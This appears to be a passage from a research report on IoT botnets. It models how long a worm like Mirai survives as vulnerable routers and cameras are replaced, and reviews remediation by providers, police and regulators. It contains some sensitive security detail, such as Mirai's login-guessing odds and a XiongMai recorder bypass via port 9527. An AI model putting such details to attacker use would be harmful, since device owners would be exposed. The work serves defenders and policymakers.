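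New versions of an even older family, Gafgyt (also called BASHLITE), are also still appearing. Gafgyt spread through factory passwords before Mirai did, and Antonakakis and colleagues treat Mirai as an evolution of it. ThaiCERT's *New C0XMO Botnet Malware Targets DD-WRT Router Vulnerability* (2026) describes a Gafgyt descendant that attacks video recorders, Android devices and routers running DD-WRT, a replacement firmware that owners install themselves. On a DD-WRT router, the maker's support dates matter less than whether the owner has kept the replacement firmware up to date, so "unpatched" is the safer description of these hosts.

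Guessing passwords also still works. RustDuck, a botnet that researchers have tracked since February 2026, guesses weak or default logins over the remote-login services Telnet and SSH, according to ThaiCERT's *RustDuck Botnet Found Targeting Routers and IoT Devices for DDoS Attacks* (2026). It also exploits software flaws, and its targets include routers, cameras, Android boxes and servers. RustDuck's victims are not all old hardware, since a device with a default password may be fully supported and run the newest firmware.

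The large botnets built from Android TV boxes fit this history less well. Lumen saw one of them, Kimwolf, triple its number of bots in a week and launch attacks of up to 30 terabits per second. DigiCert (2026) reports that Lumen's researchers blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers belonging to Kimwolf and another botnet, Aisuru. Cheap TV boxes can be sold with malware already installed, and the bot count doesn't separate these from boxes that operators took over later, so Kimwolf's size is weak evidence about how long unpatched hardware keeps a botnet alive. If a box was infected when sold, replacing it with another of the same kind may not remove a host.

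## How does a worm behave when its hosts leave only by being replaced?

A worm, such as Mirai or one of its descendants, is malware that spreads between machines by itself. If nobody patches the devices it infects, its long-term future depends on how quickly owners replace them and with what. A small epidemic model shows how replacement interacts with the much faster cycle of infection, reboot and reinfection.

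### The model

The usual starting point is the SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) applies it to computer viruses and to infections such as flu, which leave no lasting immunity. Healthy individuals catch the infection, recover after a while, and can then catch it again. Nobody dies, so the population stays constant.

That last assumption does little harm in a fast outbreak. *Virus Dynamics on k-Level Starlike Graphs* (2022) explains that modellers commonly leave out births and deaths when a disease spreads too quickly for them to matter, and include them when it spreads slowly. Mirai doubled in little more than an hour, so the retirement of old hardware had no visible effect on its first week, but over ten years retirement may be the only thing that shrinks the pool of hosts.

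Suppose that N vulnerable devices are in service and the worm has infected I of them. The number of infected devices then changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(N − I) − (γ + μ)I.

The first part is the rate of new infections. N − I devices are vulnerable but not infected, and β is the rate at which one infected device infects any particular one of them. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *IoT Security*, worked out this part for Mirai from its source code. A bot picks addresses at random from about 3.4 billion. If it hits a device whose login is on Mirai's list, ten random guesses succeed with probability 1 − (61/62)^10, or 15%. So β is the bot's scanning rate, divided by 3.4 billion and multiplied by 0.15. β doesn't depend on N, so if half of the vulnerable devices disappear, each bot scans as fast as before but finds half as many victims.

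Ling and colleagues assumed 110,000 vulnerable devices and 27 scans per second from each bot. These values imply an initial doubling time of about 89 minutes, fairly close to the 76 minutes that Antonakakis and colleagues measured. The comparison is not an independent test, because Ling and colleagues took some of their values from the same measurements.

The second part of the equation represents losses through clearance, at rate γ, and retirement, at rate μ. Ling and colleagues used an equation with no losses, which is reasonable for the first hours of an outbreak but not for a period of years.

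When almost every device is still uninfected, one infected device causes βN new infections per unit of time and stays infected for 1/(γ + μ) on average. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number:

R0 = βN/(γ + μ).

Even with a high R0, the worm never holds every device at once, because some have just rebooted. Setting dI/dt to zero gives the level at which new infections and losses balance:

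I = N − (γ + μ)/β.

The amount subtracted, N/R0, is the number of vulnerable devices that are uninfected at any moment. It is also the size of the smallest pool that can support the worm. For example, if N is 100,000 and R0 is 20, about 5,000 devices are uninfected at any time. If the whole pool shrank to 5,000, the worm would begin to die out.

Many epidemic models treat removal differently. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, an infected computer leaves the epidemic when someone patches or quarantines it or when its infectious period ends, and the model ignores the removal of computers that are not infected. But someone who replaces an old camera rarely knows whether it is infected, so retirement removes infected and uninfected devices alike. N therefore needs an equation of its own:

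dN/dt = Λ − μN.

Here Λ is the number of vulnerable devices that enter service per unit of time. *Internet malware propagation* (Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) uses this equation for the total number of connected devices. In its model, new devices arrive with default passwords and old ones leave because of age. The model also includes a delay before an infected device starts infecting others, and separate groups for cleaned and protected devices. Ghosh and Kumar prove that a lasting infection exists only if a threshold value is above 1. Without the delay and the protection, their threshold is the square root of R0 as defined here, with N equal to Λ/μ, so it is above 1 exactly when R0 is.

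### If every replacement is secure

In the first case, no new vulnerable devices enter service, so Λ is zero. The pool then shrinks exponentially from its initial size N0:

N(t) = N0 × e^(−μt).

Since β, γ and μ stay the same, the reproduction number shrinks in proportion to the pool, and after t years it is R0 × e^(−μt). The infection can sustain itself until this number reaches 1. Calling that moment T, we get R0 × e^(−μT) = 1, and therefore

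T = ln(R0)/μ.

To put this in years, we can combine Mirai's early growth with Mozi's infection lifetime and assume that devices stay in service for five years on average. The result is only illustrative, because the two measurements come from different malware and from outbreaks six years apart.

A doubling time of 76 minutes corresponds to a growth rate of 0.547 per hour. Early in an outbreak, I is tiny compared with N, so the growth rate is βN − (γ + μ), and R0 equals 1 plus the growth rate divided by (γ + μ). Mozi's mean infection lifetime of 41 hours gives γ = 0.0243 per hour. The retirement rate, μ, is about a thousand times smaller and hardly affects R0. R0 is therefore 1 + 0.547 × 41, or about 23.5. The natural logarithm of 23.5 is 3.16, so T is 3.16 × 5 years, or about 16 years.

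The other rows of the table change only the infection lifetime.

| Mean infection lifetime | R0 | T |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3.7 | 7 years |
| 41 hours (Mozi) | 23.5 | 16 years |
| 97 hours (Hajime) | 54 | 20 years |
| Until the owner retires the device | 24,000 | 50 years |

Making infections last nearly 20 times as long, from 5 to 97 hours, only triples T, because T depends on the logarithm of R0. Halving R0, for instance by halving the initial number of vulnerable devices, shortens T by ln(2)/μ, or 3.5 years, which is one half-life of the hardware. If owners replaced their devices twice as fast, T would fall from 16 years to eight.

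The 41-hour figure is probably too low, since Böck and colleagues could not follow a Mozi infection across a reboot. The growth rate may also be too low, since Antonakakis and colleagues thought Mirai's loader might have been a bottleneck. Correcting either figure would raise R0 and lengthen T, though not by much.

The model also gives the number of infected devices over time. The following figures assume one million vulnerable devices at the start and an R0 of 23.5.

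| Year | Vulnerable devices in service | Infected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 957,000 | 96% |
| 5 | 368,000 | 325,000 | 88% |
| 10 | 135,000 | 93,000 | 69% |
| 15 | 50,000 | 7,000 | 14% |

For the first few years, the number of infected devices falls about as fast as the hardware is replaced, but later it falls much faster. Between years 10 and 15, the pool loses 63% of its devices, while infections drop by 92%. Counting only infected devices would therefore overstate how quickly the vulnerable hardware is disappearing.

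At T, about 43,000 vulnerable devices remain, and roughly a thousand of them are still infected. From then on, each infected device causes less than one new infection on average, and the last infections end about half a year later. The 43,000 devices stay open to attack, so a worm that scans faster or guesses passwords better could still spread among them.

The sixteen-year figure also holds only if the malware keeps working. Mirai depends on its operator's loader, so if the operator's servers go offline, β drops to zero and the remaining infections clear within weeks. Mozi doesn't need its operator's servers to spread, so a worm of its type could more plausibly survive for a very long time.

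### If shops still sell vulnerable devices

In the second case, some buyers replace an old vulnerable device with a new vulnerable one. With a constant inflow Λ, the pool no longer shrinks to zero but settles at

N = Λ/μ.

If 100,000 vulnerable devices enter service each year and stay for five years on average, the number in service settles at 500,000. The worm can survive indefinitely if that is more than the minimum it needs.

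Few sales are needed to reach that size. In the example with one million devices, owners replace 200,000 a year at first, and the worm needs a pool of about 43,000. An inflow of about 8,500 vulnerable devices a year, a fifth of the pool, maintains it. That is 4.3% of the 200,000 replacements, or one in 23.5. The table shows how T changes with the number of vulnerable devices entering each year, which is fixed in each case and given as a share of those 200,000.

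| Vulnerable devices among the replacements | Time until the worm can no longer sustain itself |
|---|---|
| None | 16 years |
| 2% | 19 years |
| 4% | 30 years |
| 5% | Never |

At 5%, the pool settles at 50,000 devices, of which the worm infects about 7,000. In this model, a small supply of vulnerable products sustains only a small botnet. Ghosh and Kumar found the same gradual transition numerically, with the lasting level of infection close to zero just above the threshold and rising from there.

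People add to the inflow from shops by plugging in second-hand devices. Böck and colleagues mention that an internet provider can also expose devices by giving individual addresses to customers who previously shared one. A new exploit can add every surviving unit of a model to the pool at once, and in earlier studies, Hajime and Mirai grew immediately after their operators added exploits or passwords. If a new exploit doubles the pool, it doubles the reproduction number and extends the worm's life by 3.5 years.

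The census by Wang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many unsupported devices enter service. Their count of these devices stayed level at about 2.17 million for six months. If devices last five years on average and no new ones arrive, about 206,000 of them, or roughly 10%, should have disappeared in that time. For the total to stay level, about 430,000 units of these old models would have to enter service each year (2.17 million × 0.2).

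An inflow of that size is possible. It equals 2,700 units a year for each of the 159 models the team found online, and shops were still selling some unsupported models. But nobody has measured these sales, and the required number depends heavily on the other assumptions. If only 44% of the listed devices were real, an inflow of about 190,000 a year would be enough. A mean lifetime of ten years would halve either figure. The count is also too rough to rule out a 10% fall with no inflow.

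Each worm can exploit only some of the models, so the 2.17 million is not the pool of any single worm either. We therefore can't tell from the census whether a particular botnet has enough new hosts to last. We would need sales figures for the models it attacks and an estimate of the smallest pool that supports it.

Faster clearance raises the number of vulnerable devices the worm needs to persist. The retirement rate determines how long the pool takes to shrink to that number, and continuing sales can keep it from ever getting there.

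### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes even mixing, meaning every infected device is equally likely to reach every uninfected one. R0 has a clear meaning under this assumption, but on a general network it can differ from one machine to the next, and *On the Expected Total Number of Infections for Virus Spread* (2012) describes how to use the concept there as unclear. Even mixing is nearly accurate for Mirai, which picks public addresses at random.

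Even mixing is a poor assumption for malware that spreads only between neighbours. Farooq and Zhu (2019), in *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks*, modelled devices that infect others within radio range. As an example network, they took the locations of 652 public Wi-Fi hotspots in and around Midtown Manhattan and assumed a range of 140 metres, which gave some hotspots many neighbours and others few. As owners retire devices in a network like this, the remaining ones can end up in groups too far apart to infect one another, and the worm would then die out earlier than T. But a few devices with many neighbours can keep an infection going in a pool that would be too small under even mixing.

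Heavy scanning can also slow a worm by congesting the network. Ling and colleagues added a correction for this. With the values they chose, each bot's infection rate falls by about half when every vulnerable device is infected. The correction lowers the number of infections while the botnet is large but has almost no effect on T, because few of the remaining devices are infected by then.

Leaving out rival malware makes T too long for any single botnet, because rivals take over some of its devices. Those devices stay infected, so T is a better estimate for all the malware that uses the same flaw than for one operator's botnet. The error should be small for Hajime and Mozi, since they hardly competed for devices.

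Assuming a constant retirement rate can bias T in either direction. If all the devices start new and last five years on average, but their retirement rate rises with age along the Weibull curve with k = 2, T falls from 16 years to 10 with R0 at 23.5, and from 50 years to 18 with no clearance. The 50-year figure therefore depends almost entirely on a few devices surviving to an age that real hardware may never reach.

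Some owners, however, keep devices far longer than others. If four fifths of the devices last 2.5 years on average and one fifth last 15 years, the mean is still five years, but T rises to 23 years. The long-lived fifth alone is large enough to support the worm for most of that time. The average lifetime is therefore not enough to predict when a worm dies out, and the oldest tenth of the devices may matter more than all the others.

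Devices can also leave in large batches. In Böck and colleagues' data, 93% of Mozi's infections were in China, Russia, India and Greece, and ten networks contained more than 80% of them. If the provider running one of those networks replaced its customers' routers, N would drop suddenly, and Mozi could end years before T. Hajime's ten largest networks contained only about 31% of its infections, so one provider replacing its routers would usually have less effect.

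The assumption with the largest effect is that no device gains immunity, so a device that loses its infection is immediately vulnerable again. Farooq and Zhu make the same assumption, which suits a camera that reboots with its factory password. Ghosh and Kumar instead assume that owners can protect a device by changing its password or resetting it, and that this protection later wears off. At their illustrative rates, there would be about 23 protected devices for every vulnerable one before any organised campaign to protect devices. Owners of neglected equipment surely protect their devices far less often than those rates assume.

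Even very rare fixes would add up, because infections end so often. If an infection lasts 41 hours on average, a device that is almost always infected is cleared more than 200 times a year. If in one of every thousand cases the owner reboots the device and also sets a strong password, and never changes it back, about 20% of the infected devices leave the pool each year. Retirement removes as many, so T falls from 16 years to about nine. The password on a XiongMai recorder is fixed, so its owner can't make this repair, and the 16-year estimate is more realistic for those devices.

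## What removes vulnerable devices before they wear out?

In the epidemic model, a vulnerable device left the pool only when its owner replaced it. In some networks, Mirai lost its hosts far faster than replacement alone could remove them. Between 21 September 2016 and 28 February 2017, the number of bots that Antonakakis and colleagues saw at Telefónica Colombia fell by 38,589, or 98.5%. It fell by 90.2% at VNPT in Vietnam and by 80.2% at Claro in Brazil. If devices stay in service for five years on average, replacement would take about 21 years to remove 98.5% of them.

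These three networks account for 30% of Mirai's total decline over those months. Antonakakis and colleagues say the losses suggest that some operators took action, but they did not establish what the action was. Whatever happened was local, since Telefónica's network in Argentina grew from roughly 100 bots to about 3,400 in the same period.

### Filters and pushed patches

An internet provider's simplest measure is to block Telnet. Everything sent to a customer's camera passes through the provider's equipment, which can drop any connection request addressed to the Telnet ports. The scanning bot gets no answer, so it never tries a password. An infected camera keeps the malware until it reboots, after which the malware can't get back in from outside.

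A provider can also block the IP addresses of the servers that control the bots or distribute the malware, as APNIC's *Preparing for the next large-scale IoT botnet attack* (2021) recommends. Only 7% of the malware samples studied for the article looked up their servers by domain name. Most contained fixed IP addresses, which a provider can block easily as long as it keeps its list current.

Filters can also lower the count of infected devices while the malware is still running. A network telescope detects only the scans that leave a provider's network, so it misses infected devices if their provider blocks outgoing Telnet traffic. This may explain part of the fall in Colombia.

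A filter on one port does not protect the others. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that web ports had overtaken Telnet as Mirai's main way in by 2018. Few households need Telnet access from outside, but many people check their cameras while away, and blocking incoming web traffic would stop some of them from doing so. The protection also ends if the owner moves to a provider without a filter.

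A patch pushed to a device removes the flaw itself. Many routers supplied by internet providers regularly contact a management server, which lets the provider change settings or install new firmware. After Deutsche Telekom's automatic update in 2016, infections in Europe had fallen again within about two weeks.

This works only if the provider manages the device and the maker has written a fix. Providers usually don't manage cameras bought from a shop, and makers usually haven't written fixes for unsupported routers. The management link can also be the weak point, as it was for Deutsche Telekom's customers. APNIC describes malware that switches off the provider's remote administration once it has control, so a provider may be unable to reach the routers it most needs to repair.

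### Putting customers in quarantine

A provider can still contact the owners of devices it can't manage, because it knows which customer is behind an address. Outside researchers usually don't. Çetin and colleagues found that more than 87% of Mirai-infected addresses were in consumer broadband networks, so in principle providers could contact the customers behind most of them.

They tested it with a European provider that has several million customers. When the provider learned of an infection, it could place the customer's connection in a "walled garden", a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 websites, including banks, webmail and antivirus tools. Anyone who tried to open another page saw a notice about the infection and advice on removing it. Customers could release themselves at once by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection, though they lost that option after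 two more quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask staff for help, or wait 30 days for automatic release.

The study covered 220 customers. From June to October 2017, the researchers observed 97 whom the provider quarantined with its usual notice. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned the other 123 to quarantine with a clearer notice, an email with the same advice, or a control group that was not notified for 14 days. They also followed customers of the provider's cheaper brand and its business service, who received no notices.

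| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Control group, no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, usual notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The researchers counted a device as clean if their telescope, decoy devices and outside reports showed no infection at the end of the 14 days or in the following 21. The extra three weeks kept them from counting a device as clean just because it had gone quiet for a few days.

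Quarantine clearly helped, but its effect was smaller than the 92% cleanup rate suggests, because 74% of the control group became clean without any notice. The 18-point difference is statistically significant, although it rests on about 80 people. The email made no measurable difference. The researchers also could not show that the clearer notice worked better than the old one, so losing the connection probably mattered more than the wording.

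Reboots explain many of the unprompted recoveries. In the control group, 37% of infections appeared only once or twice and disappeared from the telescope data within an hour. Business customers took longer to become clean, and Çetin and colleagues suspect this is because businesses leave their equipment on all the time.

A reboot should not keep a device clean for long, though, and the team confirmed this in the laboratory. They infected a camera, a printer, a router, three storage devices and a satellite receiver with Mirai, then restarted them, which stopped the malware on all seven. After the team reconnected them to the internet, six were infected again. On average, this happened within two minutes for the router and within 47 minutes for the storage device that took longest. Only the camera stayed clean for the full 48 hours, because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each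 wrong password.

Yet only five of the 97 customers in the first group showed another infection in the next five months. Something more than a restart must have happened in most homes, and the interviews partly explain what. Of the 76 customers who agreed to talk, 60 remembered reading the notice. Twenty-two of them had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something. One had updated firmware, and one said the device was now in the trash. In messages to the provider, about a third of the quarantined customers reported running a virus scanner on their PC, which does not remove malware from a camera, but many of them had also unplugged a device.

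Some of these repairs last only until someone resets the device or plugs it back in. Resetting the router may also have helped, because on some models a reset closes openings that had exposed devices inside the home.

None of this explains why most devices in the control group were not seen infected again either. Çetin and colleagues call the low reinfection rate a mystery. Other malware that their instruments could not recognise may have taken over some of the devices, a possibility they consider unlikely but can't rule out.

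If most devices do become safe after one infection, the model's 16-year estimate for a worm's survival is much too long, at least for networks like this one. But the number of Mirai infections the telescope recorded worldwide stayed roughly constant during the study, so new hosts must have replaced the ones that left. Böck and colleagues, whose Mozi bots were mostly in China, Russia, India and Greece, concluded that the same devices kept coming back. Results from one European provider may not apply to those networks.

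Quarantine also reaches fewer devices than the success rate suggests. The provider acted only on reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks compromised machines, and on a typical day these reports covered about a tenth of the infected customers the telescope detected. Handling the cases also costs money and annoys customers. Of the 137 quarantined customers, 22 told the provider they couldn't work, and six threatened to cancel. Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers will adopt quarantine unless the law requires it.

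### A repair that left another way in

A maker can also believe it has fixed a device when it hasn't. After the 2016 attacks, XiongMai began selling recorders with Telnet switched off. In 2017 Tony Gee of the security firm Pen Test Partners bought several for a demonstration. ITPro's *Software fix for Mirai-infected IoT devices 'fails'* reports that he connected to a different port, 9527, which accepted the same login as the recorder's web page, often "admin" with no password. From there he gained full control and could turn Telnet back on.

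The change would have stopped the original Mirai, which did not use port 9527, but a new version would need only one more step to get around it. It also applied only to new recorders, not to those already in people's homes. It was still an improvement on a password that nobody can change, because an owner could presumably close the new opening by changing the web password.

### Destroying the device

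In March 2017 someone began attacking vulnerable devices to break them. The malware, BrickerBot, got in through the same kinds of weak logins as Mirai and then damaged the device's software. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, reported in an alert that most targets of the first version were Ubiquiti network devices with outdated firmware. The security company Radware ran the attack's commands on a camera that Mirai could infect. Radware's *BrickerBot* reports that the camera lost its connection, did not respond after a reboot, and still did not work after a factory reset.

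When he retired that December, BrickerBot's self-described author, Janit0r, claimed it had destroyed more than 10 million devices. That figure is doubtful. Gee thought the attack had failed on most XiongMai recorders because their cut-down version of Linux lacked the tools the attack needed. The number of Mirai infections also stayed roughly level between February and September 2017. These counts are too rough to rule out a moderate loss, but they should have shown some decline if BrickerBot had destroyed millions of Mirai's potential hosts.

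On 10 April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their internet and telephone connections. All the affected customers had the same modem model, the Zyxel HN51. The company blamed a "malicious hacking event", according to *US ISP Goes Down as Two Malware Families Go to War* (2017). Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on the network, but other malware had just infected the same modems, so he couldn't be sure which had caused the outage. Security Intelligence's *Did an IoT Device War Take Down Sierra Tel* says that the company soon ran out of replacements and that the last customers got theirs on 22 April, so the whole model had left the network in 12 days.

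### The October 2023 router attack

A much larger case followed six years later, when routers at one American provider permanently stopped working between 25 and 27 October 2023. They showed a steady red light, and resetting them did not fix them. Lumen (2024) does not name the provider, but CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024) identifies it as Windstream, which serves 1.6 million subscribers in 18 states.

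Lumen traced the attack to Chalubo, malware that criminals had used since at least 2018 and that lets an operator run any script on an infected router. The researchers never recovered the code that did the damage, but they think the attacker used Chalubo to fetch it and then corrupted the firmware. They are confident the act was deliberate, partly because it stayed within one provider's network.

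The well-known figure of 600,000 destroyed routers is probably too high. Slashdot, quoting Ars Technica, traces it to scans in which 179,000 ActionTec and 480,000 Sagemcom routers had disappeared, 49% of the provider's total. Lumen revised its report in June 2024 and now thinks the attack mainly hit ActionTec routers. It suspects that the provider's own countermeasures hid the Sagemcom routers from the scans.

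Other scan figures fit the revision. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* reports 875,000 Sagemcom, 230,000 ActionTec and 136,000 other routers on 24 October. Three days later, the ActionTec routers were all offline and fewer than 90,000 Sagemcom routers remained, but the "other" group had grown by about 360,000. Since no provider can deliver that many new routers in three days, many of the Sagemcom routers were probably still running but were now classified as "other".

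The attack on Windstream's routers was an accidental experiment in mass replacement. If it destroyed only the ActionTec routers, between 14% and 19% of the network's routers were gone in three days. At a mean service lifetime of five years, ordinary replacement would take nine months to a year to remove as many. After the attack, Windstream had to send out new hardware, which it could do because it knew which customers had which router.

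The effect on the malware was smaller. Chalubo remained highly active in November and into early 2024. In October, Lumen had counted more than 330,000 addresses worldwide that stayed in contact with Chalubo's servers for at least two days, and the attacker had used only one of about 45 control panels. Even a worm confined to a single network could survive such a loss. In the epidemic model, halving the pool lowers the reproduction number from 23.5 to about 12, still far above the level at which the worm dies out.

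It's also unclear whether the replacements were any safer. Lumen found no published flaw for the two ActionTec models and suspects the attacker used a weak password or an administration page open to the internet. If Windstream set up the new routers the same way, they would have been just as easy to take over.

One subscriber put their losses from the outage at more than $1,500, according to CircleID. Much of the service area is rural, and Lumen warned that residents may have lost access to emergency services, farmers may have lost crop monitoring during the harvest, and health workers may have lost access to patients' records. In a planned replacement, users would have received new routers before the old ones stopped working.

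### Court-approved clean-ups and seizures

Police have tried to remove malware while leaving the router working. In January 2024 the U.S. Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers in the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used to hide their traffic. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported. The FBI also blocked the routers' contact with the machines that controlled the botnet, but restarting a router would undo the block, and the department warned that the router could then be infected again.

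A second operation, which the department announced that February, went somewhat further. Criminals had used factory passwords to infect Ubiquiti routers with Moobot, a Mirai variant, and Russian military intelligence had then taken over the botnet. The FBI used Moobot itself to delete the malicious files, then changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management from the internet. This also kept new attackers out, but a factory reset removed the block and restored the factory password.

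In September 2024 the FBI took control of the servers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices and sent the malware a command to disable itself. This cleared far more infections than the earlier operations had, but it did not repair the flaws that had let the malware in.

Seizing servers and domain names does even less to the devices. In May 2025 American authorities seized the websites of Anyproxy and 5socks, two services that sold access to old routers, but the routers stayed as vulnerable as before. The SocksEscort takedown of March 2026 also left the devices vulnerable.

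Such operations can still be worthwhile because they stop an ongoing crime and force the operator to rebuild. But these court orders depend on national jurisdiction, and most of the infected devices that Böck and colleagues counted were outside the United States.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who can act | How fast | Does the device leave the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | Owner | Minutes | No. Six of seven test devices caught Mirai again, most within an hour |
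| Filter on the line | Internet provider | At once for new infections; existing ones last until a reboot | Only while the filter works, and only for the ports it covers |
| Pushed patch | Provider or maker with remote access, if a fix exists | About two weeks for most of the European routers in 2016 | Yes, for the flaw that the patch repairs |
| Email notice | Provider | No measurable effect | Only if the owner acts, and few did |
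| Quarantine | Provider, then owner | Median of 26 hours | If the owner unplugs, shields or repairs the device |
| Corrected new models | Maker | As fast as people buy them | No. Devices already sold stay vulnerable |
| Court-approved clean-up | Police with a court order | Quick once it starts, after a long investigation | Usually not, or only until a restart or reset |
| Seizure of servers or domains | Police | Quick once it starts, after a long investigation | No |
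| Destruction by malware | An attacker, illegally | Three days in 2023; replacements took 12 days at Sierra Tel | Yes, though its replacement may be vulnerable too |
| Ordinary replacement | Owner | Years | Yes, though its replacement may be vulnerable too |

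## Can support rules and replacement orders shrink the pool?

Governments can change three quantities in the epidemic model. Security rules for new products reduce the number of vulnerable devices that enter service each year. Longer support shortens the part of a device's life when nobody will patch it. Orders, warnings and subsidies can raise the retirement rate. Most laws so far apply to new products, so they do little about the routers and cameras already in people's homes.

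### Rules for new devices

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). From 11 December 2027, connected products sold in the EU must have no known exploitable flaws and come with secure default settings. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user turns this off, which would help protect devices whose owners never look for a fix.

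A firm that sells another company's hardware under its own name counts as the manufacturer and has to deal with flaws in the components it bought. Under this rule, every brand that built a recorder around a XiongMai board would have been responsible for the board's fixed password. Importers may not bring in a product if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules.

The main requirements don't apply to units that the maker or importer supplied before December 2027, unless someone later modifies them substantially. A shop can keep selling a camera that an importer delivered in November 2027, even if the camera doesn't meet the new rules.

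The Act's reporting duty does cover older devices, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026). Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details, and 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a final report. Makers must also inform affected users.

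The reporting duty also covers unsupported products. If a maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in a router it discontinued ten years ago, it has to warn the owners but doesn't have to fix the router. Many makers don't know who bought their products, so the warning may reach few of them.

The UK's rules took effect earlier and require less. Since April 2024, its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has banned default passwords that many units share. Makers of connected consumer products must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The password rule would have kept the original Mirai out of new devices. But the law sets no minimum support period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one.

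In the United States, the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 generally stops federal agencies from buying connected devices that fall short of official security standards, unless the agency grants a waiver. It affects households only if makers build their consumer products to the same standards. By September 2026 no agency had reported a waiver, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026). That may not mean every purchase met the standards, because seven of the 22 agencies in the review had not completed a first inventory of their devices.

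### Longer support

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to fix flaws for as long as they expect the product to be in use, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Its preamble says makers should support products such as routers and modems for longer, because people often use them for more than five years. If makers choose periods that look too short, the European Commission can set a minimum for a whole product category. Makers must tell buyers the month and year support ends, and the device must show a notice when it does, if technically feasible.

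The effect of a five-year support minimum depends on how long people keep their devices. The earlier example assumed a model sold over three years, a mean service lifetime of seven years, and support that ended two years after the last sale. If support instead lasts five years after the last sale, the share of units still running when it ends falls from 61% to 40% under the constant retirement rate, and from 82% to 51% under the Weibull curve. Under the constant rate, the average unit then spends 2.8 years without support instead of 4.3.

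Matching support to the average service lifetime would still leave many devices unsupported. If every unit got updates for seven years from the day of sale, the average lifetime, between 37% (assuming a constant retirement rate) and 46% (assuming Weibull-distributed lifetimes) would still be running when the updates stopped.

### How long the old stock would last

If every device sold from a certain date is secure and stays secure, the stock of older devices shrinks only through retirement. At a constant retirement rate and a mean service lifetime of L years, that stock halves in L × ln 2 years and falls to a tenth in L × ln 10 years.

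| | Mean lifetime of 5 years | Mean lifetime of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, constant rate | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
| A tenth left, constant rate | 11.5 years | 23 years |
| Half left, Weibull (k = 2) | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| A tenth left, Weibull (k = 2) | 6.6 years | 13.1 years |

The Weibull rows assume sales were steady before the cut-off, so the old stock includes devices of every age. The share left is then 1 − erf(t/λ), where erf is the error function and λ is the scale of the curve.

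If the cut-off were 11 December 2027 and devices lasted ten years on average, retirement at a constant rate would remove half of the old stock by late 2034 and leave a tenth at the end of 2050. If devices wear out along the Weibull curve instead, the stock would fall to a tenth in early 2041. A tenth may still be enough for a worm, which needed only 4.3% of the original pool in the earlier example.

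These figures are also optimistic, because the new devices will eventually lose support too. In a steady market with a constant retirement rate and a mean device lifetime of L years, the share of devices in service that have outlived S years of support is e^(−S/L). With five years of support and a ten-year mean lifetime, that is 61%. Ten years of support would lower it to 37%. Some unsupported devices have no known flaw, but judging by the D-Link data, most models probably get one eventually. A support rule can therefore shrink the pool and keep it smaller, but it can't empty it.

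### Orders and warnings to replace old equipment

Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which CISA issued on 5 February 2026, is the most direct attempt to raise the retirement rate. It orders US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, meaning routers, firewalls and other equipment at the boundary between a network and the internet. It also covers agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and hosted services, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*.

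MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Rip and Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* gives the timetable:

| Time after the order | Date | What agencies must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2026 | Made an inventory of unsupported devices |
| 12 months | February 2027 | Removed the first devices and begun replacing them |
| 18 months | August 2027 | Removed all the unsupported devices they identified |
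| 24 months | February 2028 | Set up a permanent process for finding devices that are close to losing support |

Agencies must immediately update supported devices that run outdated software, unless the update would harm a critical function. Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026) reports that CISA gave agencies a list of unsupported models but will not publish it. Other owners have to ask manufacturers whether their devices are still supported.

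Full compliance would make a large difference on these networks, because ordinary replacement would remove only about 26% of the devices in 18 months if they normally last five years. But Jacobs notes in *CISA is ordering US federal agencies to remove outdated routers and firewalls* that the directive carries no financial or legal penalties.

Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline in an earlier CISA directive on cloud security, and that 78 still fell short the following February. The inspector general who reviewed them concluded that CISA lacks the power to enforce its directives. Changing cloud settings is a different task from replacing hardware, so these figures don't predict how many routers agencies will replace, but they show that a binding order can remain unfulfilled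 for months after its deadline.

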